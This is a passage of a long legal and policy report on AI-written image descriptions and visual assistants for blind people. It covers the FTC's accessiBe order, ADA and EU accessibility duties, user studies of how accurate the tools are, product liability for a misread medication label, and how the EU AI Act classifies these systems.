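The complaint gives no error rate for the image descriptions, but the FTC didn't need one. A site complies with WCAG only if every element meets every relevant requirement. If a tool has a 99% chance of describing each image adequately and its errors are independent, the chance that it adequately describes all 200 images on a site is about 13% (0.99²⁰⁰). Promising compliance for any website is therefore a much stronger claim than promising good descriptions, and a regulator can disprove it with far fewer examples. According to the FTC, accessiBe's own testers had found errors on nearly all the sites they checked by hand.

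The FTC also accused accessiBe of paying for articles that looked like independent reviews. The company paid one web-design publication $1,900 for a review and approved the text before it ran. Disclosure matters here because a small business that can't test a tool itself will probably look for reviews.

### What the order requires

The FTC's *Decision and Order*, issued on 21 April 2025, lasts at least 20 years. The commissioners approved it by three votes to none, according to the FTC. Under its main terms, accessiBe must:

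- have competent and reliable evidence before claiming that a product makes any website comply with WCAG, keeps it compliant, or performs in a particular way;
- tell customers before they pay that the product won't fix pages on other companies' domains, such as an outside booking service, unless those domains also use it;
- disclose its connections with reviewers;
- keep the evidence behind its claims for five years after it last makes them, along with any tests or complaints that contradict them;
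- pay $1 million.

The record-keeping rule could be very useful because it bars accessiBe from discarding unfavorable test results, such as a finding that its software describes steak as bread. The order doesn't require the company to run such tests or publish the results, but accessiBe will need some evidence for any claim about the software's performance.

The $1 million can go towards refunds for the businesses that bought accessWidget, but blind visitors who couldn't use the sites get none of it. The FTC does not appear to have announced any refunds by early December 2026. On its home page, reproduced in the complaint, the company claimed that 167,743 businesses trusted it. If all of them were paying customers, each would get about $6. Accessible Web, another company in the field, asked for a larger payment, but the FTC (2025) replied that the order provided "comprehensive relief overall".

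### What the order leaves alone

Like the order against Evolv, this one restricts what the company may claim about its product but doesn't take the product off the market. It sets no minimum accuracy for image descriptions and doesn't require anyone to correct existing ones. The order would allow accessiBe to sell a tool that often confuses meat with bread, as long as the company described the tool honestly.

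The company neither admitted nor denied the allegations, but its *FTC Settlement Statement* disputes them as largely based on outdated information and flawed testing. The statement adds that the FTC did not challenge accessiBe's ability to make websites comply with the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA). That is correct, but the FTC does not enforce the ADA, so the lack of a challenge does not mean the agency endorsed that ability. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2025), joined by Commissioner Melissa Holyoak, explicitly takes no position on whether the ADA makes a site's owner responsible for outside pages that the site relies on.

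An order about advertising can help disabled people indirectly, because a business that knows an accessibility tool's limits is more likely to pay someone to check its site. In *Comments to the Federal Trade Commission Regarding the accessiBe Consent Order*, Riccobono (2025) supported the accessiBe order on behalf of the National Federation of the Blind, arguing that exaggerated claims had led many businesses to hire companies like accessiBe.

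### Who answers to the visitor in the United States

A website's owner is normally responsible to a disabled visitor for its image descriptions, even if a vendor's AI wrote them. The ADA puts duties on public bodies and businesses open to the public, and an owner can't transfer those duties by buying software. The owner may be able to recover its losses from the vendor, but the visitor doesn't have to wait for that dispute to end.

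The clearest American rule covers state and local governments. In 2024 the Department of Justice required their websites and apps to meet WCAG 2.1 Level AA, including content they provide "through contractual, licensing, or other arrangements". A city that publishes an evacuation map is therefore responsible for the map's alt text, whether an employee or a contractor's model wrote it. The rule excuses failures that only minimally affect access. Alt text that misnames a plant in a photograph of the town hall might qualify, but alt text that puts a shelter on the wrong side of the river would not.

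Governments don't have to meet this standard yet. The Department of Justice's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) moved both deadlines back a year, four days before the first one.

| Public body | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Population of 50,000 or more | 24 April 2026 | 26 April 2027 |
| Population under 50,000, and special districts | 26 April 2027 | 26 April 2028 |

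The department's guide, *State and Local Governments* (2026), gives the same dates and advises public bodies to review their vendor contracts. The ADA's general ban on discrimination applies in the meantime, but the department accepts that some people will have to request accessible documents and wait for them.

One reason the department gave for the delay was that generative AI "does not yet reliably automate the remediation of inaccessible content at scale". The National Federation of the Blind had opposed any postponement, arguing that the rule was already a compromise and that public bodies can claim an exemption for undue burdens. The department's reasoning will make it hard for a city that relies entirely on a vendor's automated descriptions to argue that it had no reason to doubt them.

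The Department of Justice has no technical rule for private websites equivalent to its rule for government websites, although Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *DOJ Extends Title II ADA Web Accessibility Rule Compliance Deadlines* (2026) discusses what the government rule might imply for a future private one. Courts disagree about when the ADA covers online-only businesses, and Nakata (2026) notes in *Accessibility Legal Update August 2026* that the outcome of a case depends on where the plaintiff files it. A plaintiff who wins under the ADA can recover legal fees and get an order to fix the site, but cannot get damages. Some state laws, including California's, also allow damages.

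Mondaq's *Federal Trade Commission Orders accessiBe to Pay $1M for Misleading Claims* puts the number of these suits at more than 2,200 a year since 2018. Fredrikson, a law firm, reports that plaintiffs have sued scores of companies that used accessiBe. A blind customer sued one of them, the online glasses shop Eyebobs, in Pennsylvania in 2021, and Eyebobs later settled. Settlements create no precedent, and many of the complaints concern menus and forms as well as images. Still, the suits show that installing such a tool doesn't keep a business from being sued. accessiBe seems to have anticipated such suits, since its price list included a litigation support package with every plan.

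Hinckley Allen, another law firm, advises owners who use automated tools to verify their sites' accessibility themselves. When checking images, a shop could start with the product photographs customers need to choose and buy something.

A business that loses such a case can try to recover its costs from the vendor. QualityLogic's *Accessibility Industry Update* (2025) mentions a class action filed against accessiBe in June 2024 over its promises of compliance. Those plaintiffs can draw on the allegations in the FTC order, but the order doesn't prove them. accessiBe agreed that the FTC could treat the alleged facts as true in proceedings to collect the $1 million, but that concession doesn't extend to customers.

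### The European Accessibility Act

The European Accessibility Act has applied since 28 June 2025. It covers many consumer services, including online shops, banking and e-books, so it applies to private businesses that the American government rule does not cover. Service companies with fewer than ten staff and no more than €2 million in annual turnover or assets are exempt. Some older arrangements have until 2030 to comply.

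The Act requires websites to be perceivable, operable, understandable and robust. These are the four principles behind WCAG, though the Act does not name the guidelines. Disability World (2026) notes that in practice companies use the European standard EN 301 549, which refers to WCAG 2. The bread description would therefore be a problem in Europe too.

Responsibility again falls on the business that offers the service. The Act exempts third-party content only if the business doesn't fund, develop or control it. An online shop that pays a vendor for alt text can't easily use that exemption, but it might be able to use it for a photograph in an advertisement it doesn't control.

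National authorities enforce the Act, and each member state sets its own penalties. Consumers must be able to bring a complaint before a court or an administrative body. Businesses must also explain publicly how their service meets the requirements. A shop could use that explanation to disclose that AI writes its image descriptions, but the Act doesn't specifically require this.

### Should machine-written descriptions carry a label?

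WCAG 2 doesn't require sites to label machine-written alt text, so laws that rely on it don't either. In a comment to W3C in August 2025, Bernoth pointed out that the guidelines don't directly address AI-generated descriptions. The draft page for WCAG 3 would let a site's authors edit automatic descriptions, but it doesn't list labelling as a requirement. WCAG 3 was still a working draft in September, according to W3C (2026), and has no legal force. The EU's AI Act has separate transparency rules for AI-generated content.

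The main argument for labeling AI-written descriptions is that blind visitors would know to ask the shop before buying, or to get a second description from their own app. Alex Katsarakes, a resident in the Talent Lab of the American Foundation for the Blind (AFB), supports labels in AFB's *Beyond Alt Text* (2025), saying that if AI wrote the text, "it should say so". Katsarakes also wants visitors to be able to report errors, and people to remain the main authors of descriptions.

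Tests by the DAISY Consortium, which works on accessible publishing, support the case for caution. In *AI Generated Image Description Myths Tested*, three leading services described pictures from an open science textbook, and all of them made errors. One description put a plant in a garden that the picture didn't show, another reversed the direction of the light, and a third turned a background wall into wooden boxes. The tests were informal and used models that are now old, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Current models would probably make fewer such mistakes, given how well they did on the simple scenes that Murlidaran and Eckstein tested.

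The services in the test received the pictures without the surrounding text, so they had no information about which details the lesson needed, and better vision won't solve that problem. The textbook describes the toad in one photograph as light-coloured and covered in bright green spots. One AI description, "A green toad sits on a concrete surface", leaves out the spots and adds the concrete. Website owners can reduce this problem by giving the model the rest of the page. Asking the same service again helps less, because the answers mostly changed only in wording. DAISY concluded that a person should check any description before publication.

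A company may treat an "AI-generated" label as permission to publish poor text. Katsarakes doesn't make this objection to labels, but warns that automation creates "a false sense of completeness" and may lead companies to neglect human work. A label could make that neglect easier to excuse. It shouldn't do so legally, because "AI-generated: brown bread on white ceramic plate" is no closer to an equivalent for a picture of steak than the same text without the label.

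Labels also take time to hear. A visitor to an online shop with 40 product photographs doesn't want to hear "AI-generated" 40 times, and a warning on every image doesn't help anyone find the wrong description. Banning unchecked descriptions wouldn't be sensible either. Katsarakes accepts that a vague description can be better than silence, and a small organisation with thousands of old photographs may publish no descriptions if it has to check each one.

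A marker in the page's code would avoid most of these problems. It could record whether a machine wrote the description and whether a person has checked it, and visitors could choose whether their screen reader announces this information. Auditors could use the marker to find unchecked descriptions that an automated test would pass. The site owner would still have to decide which images a person should check first, and a photograph beside a "buy" button should come before one of the office party.

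## Visual assistants for blind people

A blind person who photographs a tin in the kitchen has to decide alone whether to believe an AI's description, whereas a website owner can check an image description before anyone hears it. Be My AI, a feature of the free Be My Eyes app, is widely used to describe such photos. The user takes a picture, the app sends it to OpenAI, and a vision-language model writes a description that the phone reads aloud. The user can then ask questions about the picture or call a sighted volunteer. Microsoft's Seeing AI, ChatGPT and Meta's camera glasses have similar features.

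Many blind people rely on vision-language models every week, often to read labels on food and medicine. American courts have not yet decided who is liable when a model misreads a label.

### What users gain

Xie, Yu and colleagues interviewed 14 visually impaired users of Be My AI for *Beyond Visual Perception* (2025). The tool helped them understand their surroundings, choose clothes and take part in social situations. It also invented details and sometimes got people's age or gender wrong. Users then relied on memory, sounds or another person's help.

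*It's trained by non-disabled people* (Garg, Tang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 86 blind and low-vision Americans who regularly used AI to describe images. About 77% used it at least weekly to identify products. When personal privacy mattered most, 56% relied mainly on AI, often because they found it embarrassing to discuss personal matters with another person. For example, a volunteer who reads someone's pregnancy test learns the result. Using AI avoids that problem, but one respondent's tool mistook a pregnancy test for a pen.

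### How many errors users catch

For *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors*, Hong and Kacorri (2024) sent 12 blind and low-vision people a phone app and 15 packaged products to identify at home. Participants photographed each product twice and said each time whether the app had named it correctly. The app was right 76% of the time. Participants caught 49% of its errors on average, and they did not do significantly better on the second attempt. Touch does not always reveal an error, since cans of Coca-Cola and Diet Coke, for example, feel the same.

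That app was a small classifier that could recognize only 15 products. A current VLM would make far fewer of these mistakes because it can usually read the word "Diet" on the can. But the remaining mistakes are just as hard to detect by touch. One of Garg and colleagues' respondents said AI had identified canned pears as canned peaches, to which the respondent's husband is very allergic.

For *Misfitting With AI* (2024), Alharbi, Lor and colleagues interviewed 26 blind people in autumn 2023 about how they verify and contest AI errors. Some shook cans or felt packaging, asked a sighted person, or tried a second app. One participant dismissed Be My AI's description of the bottles in a familiar bar because they knew the bar did not sell those brands. Such checks work only when the user already knows something about the answer. Participants also wanted a way to challenge and correct results,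 but they disagreed about whether confidence ratings would save or waste time.

Only seven of the 26 interviewees used Be My AI, which was new then, so the interviews are mostly about older tools. The strategy of checking one app against another has probably become less useful since. By 2025, according to Garg and colleagues, Seeing AI, Be My AI and ChatGPT all used a GPT-4-class model from OpenAI, so someone who compares two of them may be consulting nearly the same model twice.

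Chen and colleagues asked 15 blind and low-vision people to assess AI descriptions of nine deliberately difficult images. For some images, participants heard a single description. For others, they heard a summary of where nine descriptions agreed and disagreed, three each from models by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Participants flagged an average of 0.53 unreliable claims per image with the single description and 2.62 with the summary. They rated the descriptions' reliability at 5.78 out of 7 with the single description and 3.93 with the summary.

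The extra suspicion was mostly justified. Of the 118 claims that participants flagged with the summary, 91 were false or impossible to verify from the image, and 13 were false alarms. The rest were mainly matters of opinion. However, the method cannot reveal a mistake that every model makes, such as the misread comic-strip lettering in the test by Su and colleagues.

### Blurred labels and missing evidence

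Garg and colleagues also tested four models on 1,859 photographs blind people had taken of products. The study included only pictures in which sighted people could recognise the product. A description counted as correct only if it named the product, any visible brand and the variety, such as the flavour, without a serious error.

| Model | Clear photo | One fault | Several faults |
|---|---|---|---|
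| GPT-4.1 | 98.5% | 82.8% | 69.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.7% | 78.7% | 66.9% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 86.1% | 55.7% | 36.1% |
| Molmo 72B | 86.8% | 48.3% | 27.8% |

The photographs' faults were mostly blur, bad framing and rotation. Across all the faulty photographs, GPT-4.1 was right 74.9% of the time. Leaving out a brand counted as a failure, so not every failure was dangerous. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones probably do better. Still, an app maker that cites accuracy on clear photographs is citing results for photographs that many of its users can't reliably take. Two-thirds of the respondents who answered the question said that taking a good photograph was the hardest part of the process.

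Blind people's photographs of medicine packaging are often illegible. Garg and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of 265 such photographs, of which only 46% were legible. When the photograph is illegible, the model should usually abstain from answering.

Karamolegkou and colleagues, the researchers in Copenhagen and Edinburgh whose survey of 106 people appeared earlier, also tested whether models decline to answer when they should. They gave 13 publicly available models five kinds of task based on users' answers, and included images and videos that did not contain enough information for a reliable answer. In Hildebrandt's *When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it* (2026), Anders Søgaard, one of the researchers, says that "the most difficult questions receive the most confident answers". Hildebrandt does not report how often the models declined to answer, and the researchers presented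 the work in 2025, so it does not cover the newest models. The problem persisted late that year, when Asadi and colleagues found leading models describing images that nobody had supplied.

If a picture is unclear, Be My AI is supposed to abstain and either ask for another one or suggest calling a volunteer, according to Be My Eyes' *Using Be My AI*. Of the 47 people who commented on this feature in Garg and colleagues' survey, 26 found it helpful and 21 had mixed or negative views. Several complained that the tool told them a picture was bad but not how to fix it.

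### What Be My Eyes prohibits and what people do

In its *Terms of Service* (2026), Be My Eyes tells users not to rely on Be My AI to read a prescription dosage or check food for allergens. It also says not to use the service to cross the street or replace a white cane or guide dog. The terms took effect in February for new users and in March for existing ones. On its help pages, the company answers "No" to the question of whether Be My AI is safe for scanning medicine bottles.

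Garg and colleagues point out that several tools warn against using them to read medication labels, but people use such tools for medicines anyway. In the survey, 39 of 86 respondents (45%) said they would mostly or almost always rely on AI alone to read a medication label, and 32 (37%) said the same of allergen information. Some had already had a bad result. One said that AI had given "completely different names of medicines" from those on the packet. Another became suspicious when a prescription was taking too long to finish, and called the pharmacy.

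None of these studies counted how many people use AI to cross roads. In Hadley's *Be My Eyes*, the company's Mike Buckley describes helping a lost caller walk through a town in India by reading street signs on the caller's video. He was helping as a human volunteer, but the call shows that users bring navigation problems to the service.

The company seems to expect people to break its rules, because immediately after listing prohibited uses it "strongly" urges users who ignore the prohibitions to have a person review the result first. The advice is sensible, but the terms also prohibit sharing health information through the service. A user who follows both instructions would have to ask a friend or pharmacist instead of calling a Be My Eyes volunteer.

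### A misread dose: is the app a product?

Suppose a blind man in California uses an app to read a photo of the curved label on a bottle of blood thinner. The label says to take one tablet a day, but the photo is blurred and the app misreads the dose as four. A week later he is in the hospital with internal bleeding.

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have issued a reported judgment on a visual assistant that misread an image for a blind user. The closest cases involve chatbots, and they matter because strict liability applies only to products. EU legislators have settled whether apps count as products, but American courts are still deciding this case by case.

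In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother alleged that a chatbot app had contributed to her 14-year-old son's suicide. The company argued that software could not be a product, but a federal judge in Florida rejected that argument in May 2025. The judge treated the app as a product for defects in its design, but not for the ideas or expressions within it (Winston & Strawn, *Is an AI Chatbot a Product*, 2025). McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) see the case as part of a wider shift by courts toward treating software as a product instead of a service. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* takes the more cautious view that the ruling left the question open. That view has some force, because the judge decided only that the mother's allegations were strong enough for the case to continue, and the parties settled before she had to prove them.

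Suing in California would help the man. *Testing The Boundaries Of Product Liability For AI Products* (O'Neill and Damsky, 2025) lists California among the states where courts have treated some software as a product, citing litigation over the Uber app.

The distinction between design and expression is harder to apply to a misread label. The company could argue that "four tablets" is information, like a sentence in a book. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court refused to hold a publisher strictly liable to readers who ate poisonous mushrooms after consulting its guide. Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026) reports a related argument by Google that chatbots' dynamic outputs are unsuitable for product liability claims.

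But the court in the mushroom case distinguished books from aeronautical charts, which it compared to a compass. It also suggested that software that fails to produce its intended result might be a product. A label reader resembles a compass more than a book, because people use it to find out what is printed on a bottle, not to get opinions.

The man could also avoid much of this dispute by challenging the app's design, which let it give a dose from a blurred picture when it could have asked for another. A commentary in the National Law Review notes that AI developers may object that nobody can trace a particular output to specific programming. That may be true of the word "four", but the decision to let the app answer dosage questions from poor photographs is easy to identify.

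If a user brought a strict liability claim, Be My Eyes could object that it gives the app away and that strict liability traditionally applies to sellers. The user could reply that the company distributes the app as part of a business, since its contracts with corporate customers pay for the free service.

### Was the design defective?

O'Neill and Damsky describe two main tests for a design defect. Under the *consumer-expectations* test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The *risk–utility* test depends on how a product's dangers compare with its usefulness and whether a safer design was practical. A claimant in California can generally use either test.

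Be My Eyes' warnings weaken a claim based on consumer expectations, because a user who has heard that the app makes mistakes with medicines can hardly expect it to read them without error. The risk–utility test suits the man better. In California, once he shows that the design caused his injury, the company has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

He could propose several safer designs. The app could detect a medicine label and refuse to state a dose unless the text is sharp. It could get a second reading from another company's model and report any disagreement, as in Chen and colleagues' experiment. Or it could repeat the warning while the user is holding the bottle. He could also cite Ahmed and colleagues' training method, though the company could reply that the method made models refuse some good images.

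He must also prove what happened, and promptly saving the conversation and the prescription bottle could decide the case. Be My Eyes deletes descriptions after 30 days unless the user chooses to keep them, so someone who discovers an error in the second month of a prescription may have lost the only record of what the app told them.

### Do the warnings and the waiver protect the company?

Be My Eyes can argue that he misused the app by doing what it had told him not to do. In product liability cases, though, makers generally have to consider misuse they can reasonably foresee. The survey and the company's advice to people who ignore the prohibition make it hard to call this use unforeseeable. The company's guide for new users, "Getting Started", also lists "Reading product labels", which would include the labels on medicine bottles, among the most popular uses, though that list covers volunteers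 as well as AI.

O'Neill and Damsky describe a useful precedent on misuse, *Maynard v. Snapchat*. A driver allegedly travelled at more than 100 miles per hour while using a feature that displays the user's speed, and crashed. The Georgia Supreme Court let the injured people pursue a negligence claim because they had adequately alleged that the design created a foreseeable risk. The claim survived at that stage even though speeding is illegal.

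The warning could still reduce the man's compensation, because California deducts the claimant's share of the fault even under strict liability. If a jury valued his injury at $200,000 and found him 40% responsible for ignoring the warning, he would receive $120,000. His share of the fault might be smaller if the company had placed the warning only in its terms and help pages, and larger if the app had read it aloud just before stating the dose.

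Besides warning users, the terms make them waive all legal claims over Be My AI's output, and a separate clause caps the company's liability at $10,000. American courts generally don't let a seller use such terms to escape strict liability for injuring a consumer. They are more willing to enforce a waiver of ordinary negligence claims, although California does not allow one to cover gross negligence. If a court classed the app as a service, the man would therefore have to prove negligence and also overcome the waiver.

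The waiver probably has less effect on people who never accepted it. Be My Eyes asks users to give up claims "on behalf of yourself and everyone connected with you". If the husband with the peach allergy had eaten from the wrong can, the company would struggle to enforce the waiver against him, because only his spouse had accepted it.

The arbitration clause may be the strongest protection. Users who do not opt out within 30 days must take most disputes to a private arbitrator, individually and without a jury. American courts usually enforce such clauses. The man could still win in arbitration, but his case would probably set no public precedent for later users.

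Two lawsuits against OpenAI may show how courts treat health disclaimers. In the Social Media Victims Law Center's *Winters Complaint* (2026), Scott Winters alleges that ChatGPT-4o sent him several hundred messages containing inaccurate medical advice. He had a near-fatal blood clot in his lungs in July 2025 and says the chatbot had told him to stay in his recliner. EMARKETER's *New ChatGPT medical advice lawsuit tests limits of AI health disclaimers* reports his allegation that it first told him to see a physician but later dropped that advice. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026) reports that a student's family had sued in May, before Winters did, alleging that advice about mixing drugs led to the student's fatal overdose. The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT's 'dangerous' medical advice* nevertheless relays a description of Winters's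 suit as the first of its kind.

Neither suit appears to concern a misread image. Winters also accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence. That claim would fit the label case poorly, because reading out a printed dose is not medical advice. But a ruling on whether a chatbot's health answers can make it a defective product would apply fairly directly to visual assistants.

### App maker or model developer?

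The man can sue both Be My Eyes and OpenAI. Be My Eyes offered the app to blind people and decided how the app would handle poor pictures, and OpenAI's model produced the wrong number. Strict liability can apply to the maker of a component if the component itself was defective, or if its maker took a substantial part in building it into the final product.

In *Garcia*, the judge let claims proceed against Google on a component theory, although O'Neill and Damsky describe Google's role as supplying computing infrastructure and investment. OpenAI's part in the label case is more direct. It also worked closely with Be My Eyes before releasing GPT-4's image features widely, and that work could help show that it took part in the design.

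OpenAI could reply that a general model is not defective just because it sometimes misreads blurred text, and that Be My Eyes chose to use it where users can't check the answer. Testing the model on the same photograph would help settle this. If the model usually gives the wrong dose even from a sharp picture, OpenAI is more at fault. If it fails only on blurred pictures that the app should have rejected, Be My Eyes is more responsible. The companies' contract may determine who finally pays, but the man will probably not see it before he sues.

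A person who photographs the bottle with ChatGPT has a simpler case in this respect, because OpenAI makes both the model and the app.

### Would heavy liability take the tools away?

Be My Eyes earns nothing directly from blind people who use its free app. One large court judgment could cost the company more than it gains from offering Be My AI. It might respond by stopping Be My AI from reading medicine labels or by withdrawing the feature altogether. Blind people would then lose a tool that many of them choose over human help.

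Be My AI does not describe faces to blind users in Illinois, though it does in other states. An Illinois law restricts the use of biometric data, and lawsuits under it have cost companies hundreds of millions of dollars. Be My Eyes, which makes the app, believes its descriptions comply with the law but withholds them anyway.

The comparison with the Illinois law is limited because people can sue under that law without showing actual injury, while a product liability claim over a misread dose requires an injury and proof that the design caused it. A company with many users therefore faces enormous potential claims under the Illinois law. Ruinous liability is less likely for misread doses, though an uncertain risk can still frighten a small company and its insurers.

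Complete immunity would also be a poor answer, since it would leave injured users without compensation for errors they could not see and remove one reason to build safer apps. Blocking apps from reading any medicine label would not help much either, because some of the 39 respondents who rely on AI for those labels would turn to a general chatbot and others would guess. A few have a better option, ScripTalk, which reads prescription information aloud from a radio tag on the bottle, but the pharmacy has to supply the tag.

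The risk–utility test offers a reasonable compromise if courts apply it with the users' needs in mind. Makers would be liable for skipping a practical precaution, not for every wrong answer. Suppose two models each misread the dose on 5% of slightly blurred labels, and their errors are independent. An app that compared their readings would request a new photograph or a human check for just under 10% of labels, and would pass on a wrong dose at most 0.25% of the time (0.05 × 0.05). Models often share mistakes, so the real error rate would be higher. The app would need the second reading only for medicines, and most users would still hear their dose without asking anyone.

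## The EU AI Act: which image-reading systems it covers

The EU's 2024 AI Act applies to AI systems that companies sell or use in the EU, including American ones. Its strictest rules apply to systems it classes as *high-risk*. The provider of a high-risk system has to state how accurate it is, and the deployer has to assign someone to oversee it. Only a few rules apply to other image-reading systems. The Act gives injured people no right to compensation, so they have to seek it under other laws, such as the new Product Liability Directive.

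The Act classifies a system by what it is for, so a detector and a vision-language model that do the same job belong to the same class.

### Two ways to be high-risk

Article 6 of the Act makes a system high-risk in either of two situations:

1. The system is a product under one of the safety laws in Annex I, or a *safety component* of such a product, and the product needs an assessment by an outside body before sale. Medical devices are in Annex I.
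2. The system's intended purpose matches a use in Annex III, which lists specific uses in eight areas, including education, essential services and law enforcement.

The Annex III list is exhaustive, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The Commission took comments on the draft until 23 July. The draft's general part, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), states that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

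Promising that a person will review every output doesn't take a system out of the high-risk class, because review doesn't change the system's purpose. The provider of an Annex III system can claim an exemption under Article 6(3), for example if the system does only narrow procedural or preparatory work. A provider that claims the exemption must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people.

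### Five systems, one clear case

| System | High-risk? | Provision |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray reader | Almost always | Article 6(1) and Annex I, Section A, point 11 (medical devices) |
| Roof scorer for home insurers | No | Annex III, point 5(c), covers only life and health insurance |
| Rental car scanner | No | No matching point |
| School gun detector | Usually not | Outside Annex III, points 1, 3(d) and 6; point 5(d) might apply if it dispatches police |
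| Visual assistant for blind people | Usually not | No matching point in Annex III; Article 6(1) applies only if it is a medical device that needs outside assessment |

**X-ray readers.** EU device law sorts products into Classes I, IIa, IIb and III. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least Class IIa, and products in that class or above must be assessed by a *notified body*, an independent organisation authorised by a member state. The law firm Taylor Wessing concludes that most AI medical devices are therefore automatically high-risk under the AI Act. This applies to detectors and to VLMs that draft reports. Unlike American law, European law has no test of whether software analyses an image, so a tool that proposes a diagnosis from a radiologist's typed findings could be a device too.

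Annex III does not cover the use of car scanners to bill customers for dents. It probably wouldn't cover a car insurer's use of the scanner either, since the European Commission says the insurance point covers neither car insurance nor claims management.

**Gun detectors.** The draft guidelines place weapon detection outside the points on biometrics and law enforcement. They also exclude from those points software that detects unusual movements, including a posture that suggests someone is holding a weapon. The posture example fits the Maryland inspector general's account of the false alarm over Taki Allen. The education point covers monitoring students for prohibited behaviour, but only during tests.

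Point 5(d), on dispatching police and other emergency services, might cover some detectors. If a detector sent officers to a school automatically, its provider would struggle to argue that it only detects objects. Omnilert's alerts went first to people who could cancel them, so the case for applying point 5(d) to its system is weaker.

**Visual assistants.** EU device law covers products that compensate for a disability, so an app for blind people might count as a medical device if its maker presents it that way. It would still probably fall into Class I, where makers certify most products themselves, and would not be high-risk. If the maker offered the app for checking medicine doses, it would be more likely to need outside assessment. Be My Eyes prohibits that use, which also helps keep it out of the high-risk class.

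### Does home insurance really fall outside?

Point 5(c) covers AI for "risk assessment and pricing" of individuals in life and health insurance. An insurer that scores roofs is also assessing risk, so the question is whether the Act could be read to extend this point to homes.

The European Commission states expressly that the insurance entry in Annex III does not cover home insurance. Of the classes of non-life insurance in EU law, the Commission includes only accident and sickness cover. One argument for covering home insurance rests on the rule's purpose. Annex III groups the entry under access to essential services, and the Act's preamble justifies it by the effect on people's livelihoods. Losing home insurance can also threaten a livelihood, because a mortgage lender may require it. But the list in Annex III is exhaustive, which leaves little room for adding uses by analogy.

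The draft guidelines exclude software that evaluates only the collateral from the point on creditworthiness. That would seem to exclude a roof score that a bank might use when deciding on a mortgage, since the collateral is the house. A homeowner could also argue that the score amounts to profiling, which would stop the provider from using the exemption in Article 6(3), but a system outside every listed use doesn't need that exemption.

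The narrow reading therefore holds. The Commission could add home insurance to Annex III under Article 7, but it would have to show risks at least as great as those of the uses already listed. The damage from a wrongful nonrenewal might meet that test where other insurers have left the area, but the argument is much weaker where a homeowner can easily switch insurers.

### New dates under the Digital Omnibus

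In June 2026 the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, approved the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law that amends the AI Act and delays many of its duties for high-risk systems. According to the law firm Cooley, it took effect on 27 July, six days before those duties were due to start. Lawmakers delayed them mainly because the technical standards companies need to show compliance were not ready.

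| High-risk systems | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The delay will last longer for many products. Under Article 111(2), a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly. Selling one unit before that date is enough to exempt the whole model. A company could start selling an X-ray reader in July 2028 and go on selling the same design for years without meeting the Act's accuracy rules. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

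The exemption gives companies a reason to keep a design unchanged, even when a newer model would make fewer mistakes. Device makers that update their models often will lose the exemption sooner.

The Omnibus also moved machinery from Section A of Annex I to Section B, which already included railway equipment. The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products in Section A, but reach those in Section B only through the products' own safety laws. For example, the maker of a camera system that stops a factory robot when a worker steps too close will now follow the EU's Machinery Regulation. The Commission must add matching AI requirements to that regulation by 2 August 2028. The duties on accuracy, oversight and incident reports should still apply, though the details depend on what the Commission writes.

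Medical device makers wanted similar treatment. Parliament proposed moving medical devices to Section B, but the final law left them in Section A, according to Taylor Wessing. In December 2025, the Commission separately proposed making device law the main framework and applying the AI Act only to a limited extent (COM(2025) 1023). That proposal does not appear to have become law by early December 2026. If it passes in that form before August 2028, most of the high-risk duties may never apply directly to AI systems that read X-rays.

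The makers' complaint about duplication has some basis, because device law already requires instructions to describe a product's performance. The Omnibus partly addresses this by requiring the Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, which AI Act duties it will limit because product law protects people at least as well. Device law has no equivalent of the Act's explicit rule on automation bias, so that duty would be a poor candidate for removal.

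### Who must tell whom what

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) is a marked-up copy of the amended Act. The Omnibus changed the timing of the duties most relevant to perception errors but largely kept their substance.

| Article | Who learns what | Which systems | Does it apply yet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 and 15 | The deployer learns the system's accuracy, the metrics behind it and its known limits | All high-risk | No |
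| 14 | The person overseeing the system learns how to interpret, override and stop it | All high-risk | No |
| 26 | Affected people learn that the deployer is using AI in decisions about them | Annex III only | No |
| 26 | The provider and the authorities learn of serious incidents from the deployer | All high-risk | No |
| 50 | Users learn that they are dealing with AI, and AI-generated text carries a machine-readable mark | Any class | Yes |
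| 73 | The authorities learn of serious incidents from the provider | All high-risk | On paper |
| 86 | Affected people can ask what part the AI played in a decision | Annex III, except critical infrastructure | On paper |

**Accuracy (Articles 13 and 15).** The provider must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, along with circumstances that could reduce it. For a system that reads X-rays, these might include poor images or an unfamiliar make of scanner. Where appropriate, the instructions must also cover performance for particular groups of patients, which goes further than the American anti-discrimination rule on clinical tools.

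The Act does not specify which metrics to use. A provider could give sensitivity and specificity and leave the hospital to work out how many alerts will be false among its own patients. The provider of a vision-language model would also have to choose how to count errors in free text. Technical standards may settle some of these choices.

A public EU database will include the instructions for most Annex III systems, so outsiders will be able to read the accuracy figures. Medical devices don't have to be in that database unless they also fall under Annex III. EU device law requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and Class III devices, and many image readers are Class IIa or IIb. Patients and researchers can therefore know less about a European X-ray reader than about an American one whose 510(k) summary the FDA has published.

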